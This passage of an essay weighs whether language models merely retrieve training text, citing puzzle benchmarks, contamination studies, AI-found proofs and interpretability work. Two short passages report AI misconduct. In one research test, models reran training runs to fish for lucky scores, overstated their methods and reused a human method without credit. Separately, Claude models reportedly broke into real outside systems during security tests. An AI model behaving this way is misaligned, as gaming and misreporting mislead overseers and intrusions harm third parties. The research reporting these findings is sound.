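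Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks. With more disks, accuracy fell to near zero for all the models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and for most this happened before nine disks. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

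In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own is present. Claude failed this puzzle with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve, and it typically went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, the models' success depended more on what they had seen than on how hard the puzzle was, as we would expect if the retrieval claim were true.

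The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Lawsen says Claude mostly wrote. One of its objections is clearly correct. The Apple team tested River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which has no solution, and counted every answer as a failure. The team has since dropped those cases, but the failures with three pairs remain, and that puzzle has a solution.

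Lawsen's objection about output limits is right only for the largest towers. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models could write. The solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 and fits. Shojaee and colleagues have removed the cases above 12 disks, but the collapse begins at around eight, where the solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen answers that models often stop before they reach the limit, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early can't explain the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found, usually at around the 40th of the 255 moves for eight disks.

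Even so, those wrong moves don't prove that the models lacked the method. The researchers accepted only flawless solutions, and even a low rate of slips can ruin a long one. Someone who knows the method but slips on 1% of moves will get through 31 moves without a mistake 73% of the time, but through 255 moves only 8% of the time. Slips probably explain part of the collapse but not all of it, because Claude made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

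Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. The result is therefore weak evidence of reasoning, since a model could write a textbook program from memory. But Lawsen is right about practical reliability, because a user who needs all 32,767 moves can get them by asking for a program.

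The finding about long solutions no longer holds for newer models. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps without tools. Quanta Magazine also notes that reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon after Apple's paper came out.

### Test questions in the training text

Altered problems also help to deal with *contamination*, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training text. A contaminated test may measure memory instead of the intended skill. Researchers look for contamination in four main ways. They search the training text, or the web as a substitute, for long runs of words from the questions. They check whether the model assigns the exact wording an unusually high probability. They hide part of a question and see whether the model can restore it. They also reword questions and see whether accuracy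 falls.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, used three of these methods on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found 13.8% of them together with the correct answer. They also gave 100 questions to six models from 2024 and 2025. The models averaged 61.5% on the original wording and 54.5% when the questions described their key terms instead of naming them.

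This seven-point drop is only a rough guide to how much contamination inflates scores. Indirect wording makes a question harder even for someone who has never seen it, and with 100 questions a gap of a few points can arise by chance. GPT-4o's score rose slightly. The paper's breakdown by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points, which doesn't match the overall figure.

Reddy M and Karmakar also conclude that the models had memorised most of the questions, because a model could, on average, restore a hidden word or most of a hidden wrong answer for 72.5% of them. But filling in a missing word is close to what models learn to do in pretraining, and they can often do it for text they have never seen, as with "John Doe" in the murder sentence. The models also reproduced a hidden wrong answer word for word 14.2% of the time, which is more suspicious, although some wrong answers are easy to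 guess from the other options.

Comparing an old exam with a new one avoids the problem of rewording. Shojaee and colleagues found that models did worse on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination than on the 2024 one, even though people did better on the 2025 exam. The 2024 questions had been online for longer, so the models had probably seen some of them. Contamination is a much weaker explanation for the planning scores that Corrêa and colleagues reported, because they generated their problems for the study.

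### Best performance and consistency

A model that can solve a problem may not solve it every time. Researchers measure this by running the same question k times. The score *pass@k* counts a question as solved if at least one attempt is right, so it shows the best a model can do. The score *pass^k* counts it only if all k attempts are right, so it shows consistency. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

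pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

With p = 0.9 and four attempts, the first score is 99.99% and the second is about 66%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variants in a group. The best score was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

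Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong in four attempts, so the figures probably overstate how often models fail at everyday tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with those on text. Misreading a picture has little to do with whether a model retrieves or reasons, so most of the wrong answers aren't evidence for the retrieval claim.

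Tests on altered problems matter to anyone who relies on a model's answers. If the model's errors are random, asking the same question several times will usually expose them, because the answers will differ. If it makes the same error every time, the answers will agree but still be wrong, and asking a variant of the question may reveal the problem.

### Whether a drop in accuracy proves retrieval

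People also do worse when a problem is put in unfamiliar terms. In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, people must decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Few choose correctly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most do when a rule with the same logical form is about who may drink beer. Psychologists have disagreed about whether people who solve the beer version are reasoning or drawing on memories of similar situations.

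This weakens *PlanBench*'s assumption that real reasoning would still work if the names changed. The planning tests can't show whether it would, because they include no human comparison on the disguised problems. An early version of the work, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), reports that most of 50 people found a valid plan for a Blocksworld problem, but they saw only the plain version. Many would probably have struggled with the disguised version, which uses terms such as Harmony and Pain, at least without writing anything down.

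The drop shows that familiar words helped, and its size gives some evidence of whether the model also had a more general method. GPT-4 went from solving 210 problems to solving one and did badly even with a dictionary, so it probably didn't have much of a general planning procedure. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%, so it must have had some method that works without familiar words. It also wrote much more reasoning on the disguised problems, as a person might when working through rules with meaningless names.

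The types of error are less conclusive. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the terms in Blocksworld, and one model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%. The model always attempted a plan, but more and more of its steps were badly formed or broke the rules. Such mistakes could come from failing to keep track of unfamiliar names or from guessing based on partly recalled plans.

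A high score on a disguised test doesn't prove reasoning either. Mystery Blocksworld has been public for years, so newer models may have trained on it. Valmeekam and colleagues made the random-string version partly to check for this. o1-preview solved 224 of the random-string problems, compared with 317 in Mystery Blocksworld, but the researchers had also changed the prompt format, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

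As with multiplication, whether these results count against the smoothing version of the claim depends on what makes two problems similar. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 Blocksworld problems written in random strings, which is evidence against that version if similarity means sharing words. But if it means sharing structure, Blocksworld problems in any vocabulary are close to many solved examples, and a fair test would need problems with new structure as well as new vocabulary.

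## Results that were in no training text

Open research problems come closer to a fair test, because a model can't remember a solution that nobody has published. But a problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution. Weil deleted his post. GPT-5 had searched the literature and retrieved solutions from papers that Bloom had missed, which was still useful to mathematicians.

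One way to avoid this mistake is to use problems whose solutions exist but have never been public. Eleven mathematicians did this in early 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten research problems from their own unpublished work. OpenAI solved five of them, according to *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026). *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao describing AI as good at going through a long tail of open problems and "knocking off the easiest". By autumn 2026, AI systems were also solving problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

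### A linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees

Suppose an engineer has to connect several towns and knows the cost of each of m possible cables. The cheapest set of cables that connects every town is called a *minimum spanning tree*. A simple method sorts the cables from cheapest to most expensive and accepts each in turn unless it would close a loop. Sorting takes roughly m log m steps. Computer scientists wanted to know whether a method that makes no random choices could always finish in a number of steps proportional to m, which is the best possible because any method must look at every cable at least once.

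The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best earlier method of this kind exceeded linear time only by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which stays below 5 for any network that could physically exist. Closing this gap was still "a huge open problem for decades", until Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song closed it on 23 November 2026 in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*.

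The three authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified the argument by expert reading, simplified it and made it clearer. Other researchers soon built on the result. Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, reports that Eriksson gave an explicit limit of 944 comparisons per cable. Zadeh then adapted part of the new proof to bring the limit below 5.824, and showed that no method can always use fewer than 1.641. This is some further evidence that the proof is sound, because adapting an argument usually requires following it.

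Khanna and colleagues proved that a number of comparisons proportional to m is enough to identify the tree. To turn that into a theorem about running time, they relied on a result that Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran had published more than twenty years earlier. Specialists had known since then that such a bound on comparisons would complete the proof, but none of them had found one.

In other papers, people contributed more of the work. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), on a different problem about spanning trees, discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 discovered the first version of both main results. The authors then simplified the construction, replaced one of its parts, connected the second result to earlier work and wrote the paper.

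### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that they can. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit, although its total energy stays finite.

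According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the strategy came from two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a flow from infinitely many layers. No single layer breaks down, but the sum of all the layers does. Tao (2026) explains that each new layer is a small, rapidly varying correction, which the slower layers below it amplify exponentially until it dominates the flow. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's version needed an outside force that was not smooth, but the prize problem requires a smooth one. The missing step was a cascade of layers that keeps the force smooth.

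OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's staff also steered the search. They started on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They set up groups of *agents*, copies of a model that can use tools and exchange messages. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. The staff also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which leave out friction. About 100 agents solved it in roughly 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect each group's best ideas and share them with the others.

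The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. By then, the work on Navier–Stokes had produced about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before. No mistake in the original reasoning can pass this check, however the model arrived at the proof. As Quanta Magazine points out, people still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one they meant to prove.

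The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they didn't have to recall Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers from their weights. No published paper contained the missing step, but there is a dispute over whether unpublished work on it helped OpenAI's model.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had extended the same strategy to smooth forces for the Euler equations, using several AI models, including OpenAI's. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI tackled its proof after learning that the pair had used a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It also acknowledges that the pair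 were first to solve the Euler problem with a smooth force.

That admission matters more for credit than for the retrieval claim. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved the Navier–Stokes problem, though they said they had an unverified proof for an easier version. Even if OpenAI had trained its model on every word they typed, those words would not have included the finished proof, though they could have included an idea that made the rest much easier. OpenAI could investigate this by estimating how much the pair's data influenced the proof, but nobody outside the company has the weights and data to do so.

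The pair continued their own work, and in November, with Matei Coiculescu and heavy AI assistance, they produced a proof that the Euler equations can break down with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the proof as human-readable, and it also has a Lean version.

### Results that experts did not expect

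Most mathematicians who work on a conjecture have an opinion about whether it is true, and the literature usually reflects that opinion. A result that contradicts that opinion is therefore a harder test of the smoothing version of the retrieval claim than one that confirms it.

Matrix multiplication is a good example. The usual way to multiply two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. In the late 1960s, Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81, and researchers have since tried to find the lowest possible value, which they call ω. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls hearing colleagues "express extreme confidence" that ω is 2. OpenAI proved in November 2026 that it is exactly 9/4. A model that only pooled expert opinion about ω would have favoured 2. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because proofs are made from techniques, not opinions,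 and OpenAI had already shown in October that ω is at most 9/4. Still, the result shows that the system was not limited to the consensus in its training text.

The October result was one of 372 that OpenAI released on a single day. Another was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a good approximate solution is hard to compute. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that the proof has a Lean certificate, although hardly anyone had yet understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had tried for many years to prove the conjecture. In messages he quotes on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, she says that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the two she names for comparison. (A code here is a way of writing information so that a few random checks will reveal errors.) She also complains that the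 paper mentions earlier work without explaining why it applies, and that its citations are often irrelevant.

The retrieval claim explains the second complaint quite well, because imitating other papers can produce a citation that looks right but doesn't support the argument. The claim doesn't explain the new code nearly as well.

Some new proofs use familiar techniques. Anthropic and OpenAI settled a 1970s conjecture about algebraic formulas on the same day, and Aaronson thought their techniques looked similar. Both proofs ended with diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book".

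### What developers added to text prediction

A model trained only to predict text would be very unlikely to write any of these proofs. Developers have added further training, longer reasoning, many attempts and ways to check the results.

The further training is *reinforcement learning* on problems with checkable answers, the method behind DeepSeek's R1. The checking program gives each of the model's attempts at a problem a score r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In simplified form, training then adjusts the weights to increase

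Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) log P(answerᵢ)

where r̄ is the average score. If two of eight answers are right, r̄ is 0.25. Each right answer then counts for +0.75 and becomes more probable, while each wrong one counts for −0.25 and becomes less probable. If all eight are wrong, every term is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

At this stage, unlike in pretraining, a correct answer scores equally well whether or not it resembles anything in the corpus, because there is no document to match. Shalizi's argument that training pushes a model towards the distribution of its corpus therefore doesn't apply here.

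Long reasoning helps because a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can calculate before each token. When it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result later and continue from there. This lets the network spread a calculation over thousands of passes through the layers when one pass isn't enough.

Making many attempts is most useful with a checker. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995%. A proof checker can pick out the successful attempts, so a system that is nearly always wrong can still produce a correct proof. Without a checker, the user couldn't tell the roughly ten correct answers from the 9,990 wrong ones. The lawyer who asks about *Pell v. Marlow Drainage Board* has no such checker, because no program can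 determine from a stated holding whether the court decided it.

Having a checker to filter the model's guesses is not enough to explain the result, because N independent attempts are at most N times as likely to succeed as a single attempt. If the agents had divided their 130 billion tokens into separate attempts of 10,000 tokens, they would have made 13 million attempts, which would almost certainly all have failed if each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. The agents instead worked together and built on partial results. This is far more efficient than starting again each time, but it depends on the model proposing steps that are worth building on.

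### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and that it can narrow the range of problems the model can solve.

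Suppose, for example, that an untrained model has a 1% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while a trained one always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the untrained model scores 1% and the trained one 50%. With 256 attempts, the untrained model solves about 92% of the problems, and the trained one still solves 50%.

One reply is that many of the untrained models' successes were luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 256 times would have about a 23% chance of hitting the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as a success only if its reasoning was also correct. On that measure, the trained models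 stayed ahead even with many attempts. Researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia gave a different reply in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It could then do some tasks that the untrained model failed however many attempts it was allowed.

The disagreement is partly about what "could already produce" means. A language model gives every next token a probability above zero, so even an untrained model would write any proof if it ran for long enough. The phrase is therefore meaningful only with a limit on the number of attempts. A few hundred is a generous limit for a school competition. For the Navier–Stokes proof, an untrained model would probably need more attempts than any computer could ever make, so it seems misleading to say that the ability was already there.

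### Epoch AI's test of invention

The evidence is much less favourable to the models in machine learning research, where experiments are slow and the results are noisy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the paper about this method. They gave each model 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

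Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. The method seems to have come from older ones that Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs to get better scores by chance, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their reports, both models overstated how new and useful their methods were.

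GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training text probably included the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without acknowledgment.

This is close to what the retrieval claim would predict, since the models reused known methods and did better when the answer was in their training text. But Astra still fell short of the original result, and so did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. A lack of relevant text was therefore not the only obstacle, because the models also had trouble carrying out an idea that was available to them. However, the test covers only one invention.

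The difference from mathematics may have more to do with how easily results can be checked than with novelty. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that agents have made progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but argues that much of AI research lacks such easy verification. Models can also speed up research a great deal without inventing methods themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the evaluation organisation METR found Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research.

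A stricter test would be to train a model only on text from before a chosen date and ask it to make a discovery that came later. If a model trained on nothing later than 1911 worked out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, recall could not explain the result. A failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than current models train on.

### Whether such systems have goals

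Shalizi infers from the retrieval claim that models lack even the kind of goal a thermostat has, in the limited sense that it acts to restore a set temperature whenever the room gets too warm or too cold. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about Claude models that had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, and Anthropic found that they discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly. By the thermostat's standard, this is clearly goal-directed behaviour, though it doesn't show that the models wanted anything. Shalizi could answer that the models were only writing what a determined intruder would write. Even so, the owners of those systems would have been wrong to expect no goal-directed behaviour from the models.

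### What "recombination" still excludes

The copying version of the retrieval claim can't account for these results, because nobody had written the proofs down. (Yann LeCun's related view is safer, since he makes an exception for mathematics and code.)

The smoothing version fails if similar problems are those that share words or a topic, because many people had written about minimum spanning trees and ω without coming near the solutions. If problems are similar whenever they share a kind of argument, no new proof could count against the smoothing version, just as no multiplication could. The access version is partly right, because anyone who uses the Navier–Stokes proof draws on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, and the credit dispute shows how much that connection matters to the people involved. But access to other people's writing doesn't fully describe a system that supplies a step none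 of them had found.

Defenders of the claim can still say that the models recombined existing pieces. Whether that is true depends on the size of the pieces:

| What the model recombines | What the claim rules out | How it fares |
|---|---|---|
| Passages of text | Any long answer that nobody has written | These proofs refute it |
| Published theorems and techniques | New constructions | It fits some of the proofs, but probably not the code in the Unique Games proof |
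| Words, symbols and steps of logic | Nothing | It can't be false |

The middle row is the interesting one, and mathematicians will be able to judge it better once they understand more of the proofs. The last row applies equally to people, because every proof in Lean, whoever wrote it, consists of steps allowed by a small set of fixed rules. If "recombination" is this broad, saying that a model only recombines gives no reason to expect it to fail on a problem that no document solves.

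A system can find a proof it hasn't read, because the proof follows from things that are already known. But it must have read the holding in *Pell* to know it, however well it reasons, because the judges could have decided the other way.

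## Whether models represent the world that text describes

A language model learns about courts, cities and planets only from text. Some researchers argue that training builds something inside the network that corresponds to the things described. Others, including Yann LeCun, say that language models have no model of the world. Both sides can be partly right, because people use "world model" to mean two different things.

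A network represents the world in a weaker sense if it has *internal representations*, which are patterns of activity that track features of what the text describes and influence the output. It does so in a stronger sense if it has a *world model*, which predicts how a situation will change, particularly after an action. Suppose a prompt mentions a cup at the edge of a table. The network represents where the cup is if some pattern of activity depends on whether the cup is on the table or on the floor, and later layers use that pattern. It has a world model of the scene only if it can also predict what will happen when someone pushes the cup.

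### LeCun's definition

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, uses the stronger sense. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview, he defines a world model as something that takes the state of the world at time t and an imagined action, and predicts the state at time t + 1:

next state = f(state, action)

A system with such a function can plan by trying out sequences of actions on the model until one leads to the desired state, and only then acting. LeCun says a "pure LLM" can't do this because it doesn't search.

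Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, paraphrases LeCun as saying that language models accumulate and retrieve declarative knowledge, the kind that people can state in words, so they look smarter over time without gaining a deeper model of reality. LeCun makes an exception for mathematics and code, where he thinks reasoning consists mostly of manipulating symbols. He also predicts that models will produce "nonsense" on rarer questions, because developers can train them on answers to common questions but can never cover every question.

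One of LeCun's arguments is based on amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If each eye has a million nerve fibres, each carrying one byte per second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large model. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a byte of video usually contains much less usable information than a byte of text. LeCun says that most of the detail in a video is unpredictable noise, which is why his company, AMI Labs, is building systems that ignore it.

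LeCun's exception for mathematics and code is also broad. GPT-5's plan of 1,729 steps, described earlier, was valid only because each step fitted the effects of the steps before it, so GPT-5 produced a correct account of the consequences of actions, though in a world that a few formal rules described completely. LeCun also says that systems are no longer pure language models if they generate many candidates and select among them. The proofs of autumn 2026 therefore don't contradict him, but this means his criticism applies to fewer of the systems people use. His criticism is most plausible for physical scenes, and misread pictures accounted for most of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*.

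### Finding a board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers can test for internal representations most cleanly in small worlds where they know the true state, such as the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves such as "F5, D6, C3" therefore doesn't show what colour each disc is now, and a reader has to work that out by applying the rules.

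In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT on 20 million lists of random legal Othello moves. The lists included neither the board nor the rules. On new games, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had memorised openings, the researchers trained another network without the games that began with one particular first move. Its error rate on the excluded games was 0.02%.

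A network could in principle produce legal moves without tracking the board. Li and colleagues therefore looked for the board in the network's activity with a *probe*, a small classifier that they trained separately:

1. They ran the network on many games and saved the vector at one layer after each move.
2. For each square, they trained a probe to tell from this vector whether the square was black, white or empty.
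3. They tested the probe on games it had not seen.

The best probes, which had two layers, misclassified only 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for a network with random weights. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the vector's entries, misclassified more than 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later explained these errors by showing that the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that linear probes read this accurately.

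A successful probe proves little on its own, because the probe may compute the board itself from information about the moves in the vector, and the network's later layers may never use what the probe finds. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the problem to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of places they tested. Méloux and colleagues warn that probes, and even some methods that interfere with a network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

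Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's representation of the board. They ran the network on a game, altered the saved vector until the probe read one disc as the other colour, and let the remaining layers continue, without changing the list of moves. If the later layers used the represented board, the predicted moves should be legal on the altered board. In 1,000 tests, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per test, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the vector alone.

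They repeated this with boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, and the average was only 0.06 errors. No game contains such a board, so the network can't have recalled one. Each line of discs on the board may still resemble lines from real games, so the network might apply many local rules instead of one general rule. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that later researchers who examined the network's internal calculations reported such a "bag of heuristics". These results are compatible, because a network can track a board using many separate rules.

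Similar representations exist in models trained on ordinary text. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 models the names of thousands of places, historical figures and works of art. They used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of the places, and the dates of the people and works, from the models' vectors. Most of the experiments read the vectors without changing them, so they mainly show that the information is present in a simple form, rather than that the models use it. The probes also recovered only locations and dates, not predictions of what an action would do.

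### Addition modulo 113

For simple arithmetic, researchers have worked out the whole procedure encoded in a network's weights. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37.

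There are 113² = 12,769 possible questions. A table of the answers would take about 87,000 bits, at log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits per answer. The researchers trained the network on only 30% of the questions. It first memorised those answers and got the others wrong, but after much more training it got nearly all of the others right too.

The trained network turns each number into positions on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113. The network combines the positions of a and b with the school formula

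cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and its counterpart for the sine, which gives the angle for a + b. Going past 113 causes no trouble, because the angles for 150 and 37 differ by a whole number of turns. Each possible answer c then gets a score that is roughly

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

For the right answer, every term is cos 0 = 1. One circle is not enough, because with k = 1 an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The network in the paper used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

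The researchers checked this account by editing the network. Removing these frequencies destroyed its accuracy, while removing the rest slightly improved its predictions on new questions. The network therefore had a general procedure for this task and did not retrieve its answers to the 70% of questions outside its training data.

This doesn't show that ordinary training would find such a rule. The network had about 226,000 weights, more than enough to store the whole table. Training also penalised large weights, and without a penalty of this kind the researchers' networks kept their memorised answers and never learned the rule. In this case, the pressure to find a short description came partly from the penalty, not just from prediction.

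### How larger models add

Large language models use less tidy methods. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues examined how several models with at least 6 billion weights do short sums, and found neither a general algorithm nor a stored table of answers. The models computed their answers mostly with neurons (single units of the feed-forward layers) that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and make a group of answers more likely.

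Suppose a model adds 47 and 35 using three hypothetical neurons. One raises the probability of every answer from 75 to 85, another of every even number, and the third of every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Only 82 gets all three boosts. None of the neurons stores the sum, and they also help with many other sums. But if the neurons boost a wrong answer for some unusual pair of numbers, the model makes a mistake that no one who followed the method taught in school would make.

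*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mixture in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Anthropic researchers used *circuit tracing*, which replaces the model's feed-forward layers with a larger set of units that are easier to label, and traces how these units influence one another on a single prompt. They then tested the results by changing activity in the original model.

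When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the size of the answer and another computed the last digit, which must be 5 when numbers ending in 6 and 9 are added. Together they gave 95. The second path works like a small table of last digits, so part of the method is still lookup, but the table needs only 100 entries, compared with 8,100 for all pairs of two-digit numbers. The same path was also active in very different texts, such as a list of references where the model had to predict the year of a journal volume.

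When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. The retrieval claim explains that reply well, since people usually explain addition this way, but it doesn't explain the calculation itself, which used a method that textbooks don't teach.

The same paper gives evidence of planning, which Shalizi says language models don't do. Before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, units for possible last words such as "rabbit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model planned only a few words ahead, but the activity represented a future state of the text and shaped the words leading up to it.

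### The taxi model's street map

These studies show that representations can exist, but a partial representation may be enough to predict text well. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested how complete such a representation was. They trained networks on routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NW, E". The networks learned to predict the next turn without seeing a map.

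One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes in simulated traffic, and one from random routes. All three did extremely well on standard tests. Their top choice for the next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and a probe identified the taxi's current intersection from their internal activity more than 90% of the time.

The researchers argued that such tests are too easy because many different places allow the same next turn. They proposed comparing two routes that take different streets to the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The possible continuations from there are the same, so a network with the right map should accept the same ones after either route. They also forced the taxi into detours by replacing some of the network's turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest.

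| Routes in training | Accepts the same continuations | Valid routes without detours | With detours at 10% of turns | With detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest in traffic | 5% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random | 50% | 99% | 100% | 51% |

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that the third network's routes implied. Their program added a false street only when it couldn't fit a route to the real ones. The map still had streets that were labelled northwest but ran east, and flyovers that crossed other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the program drew a map much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network had no coherent map.

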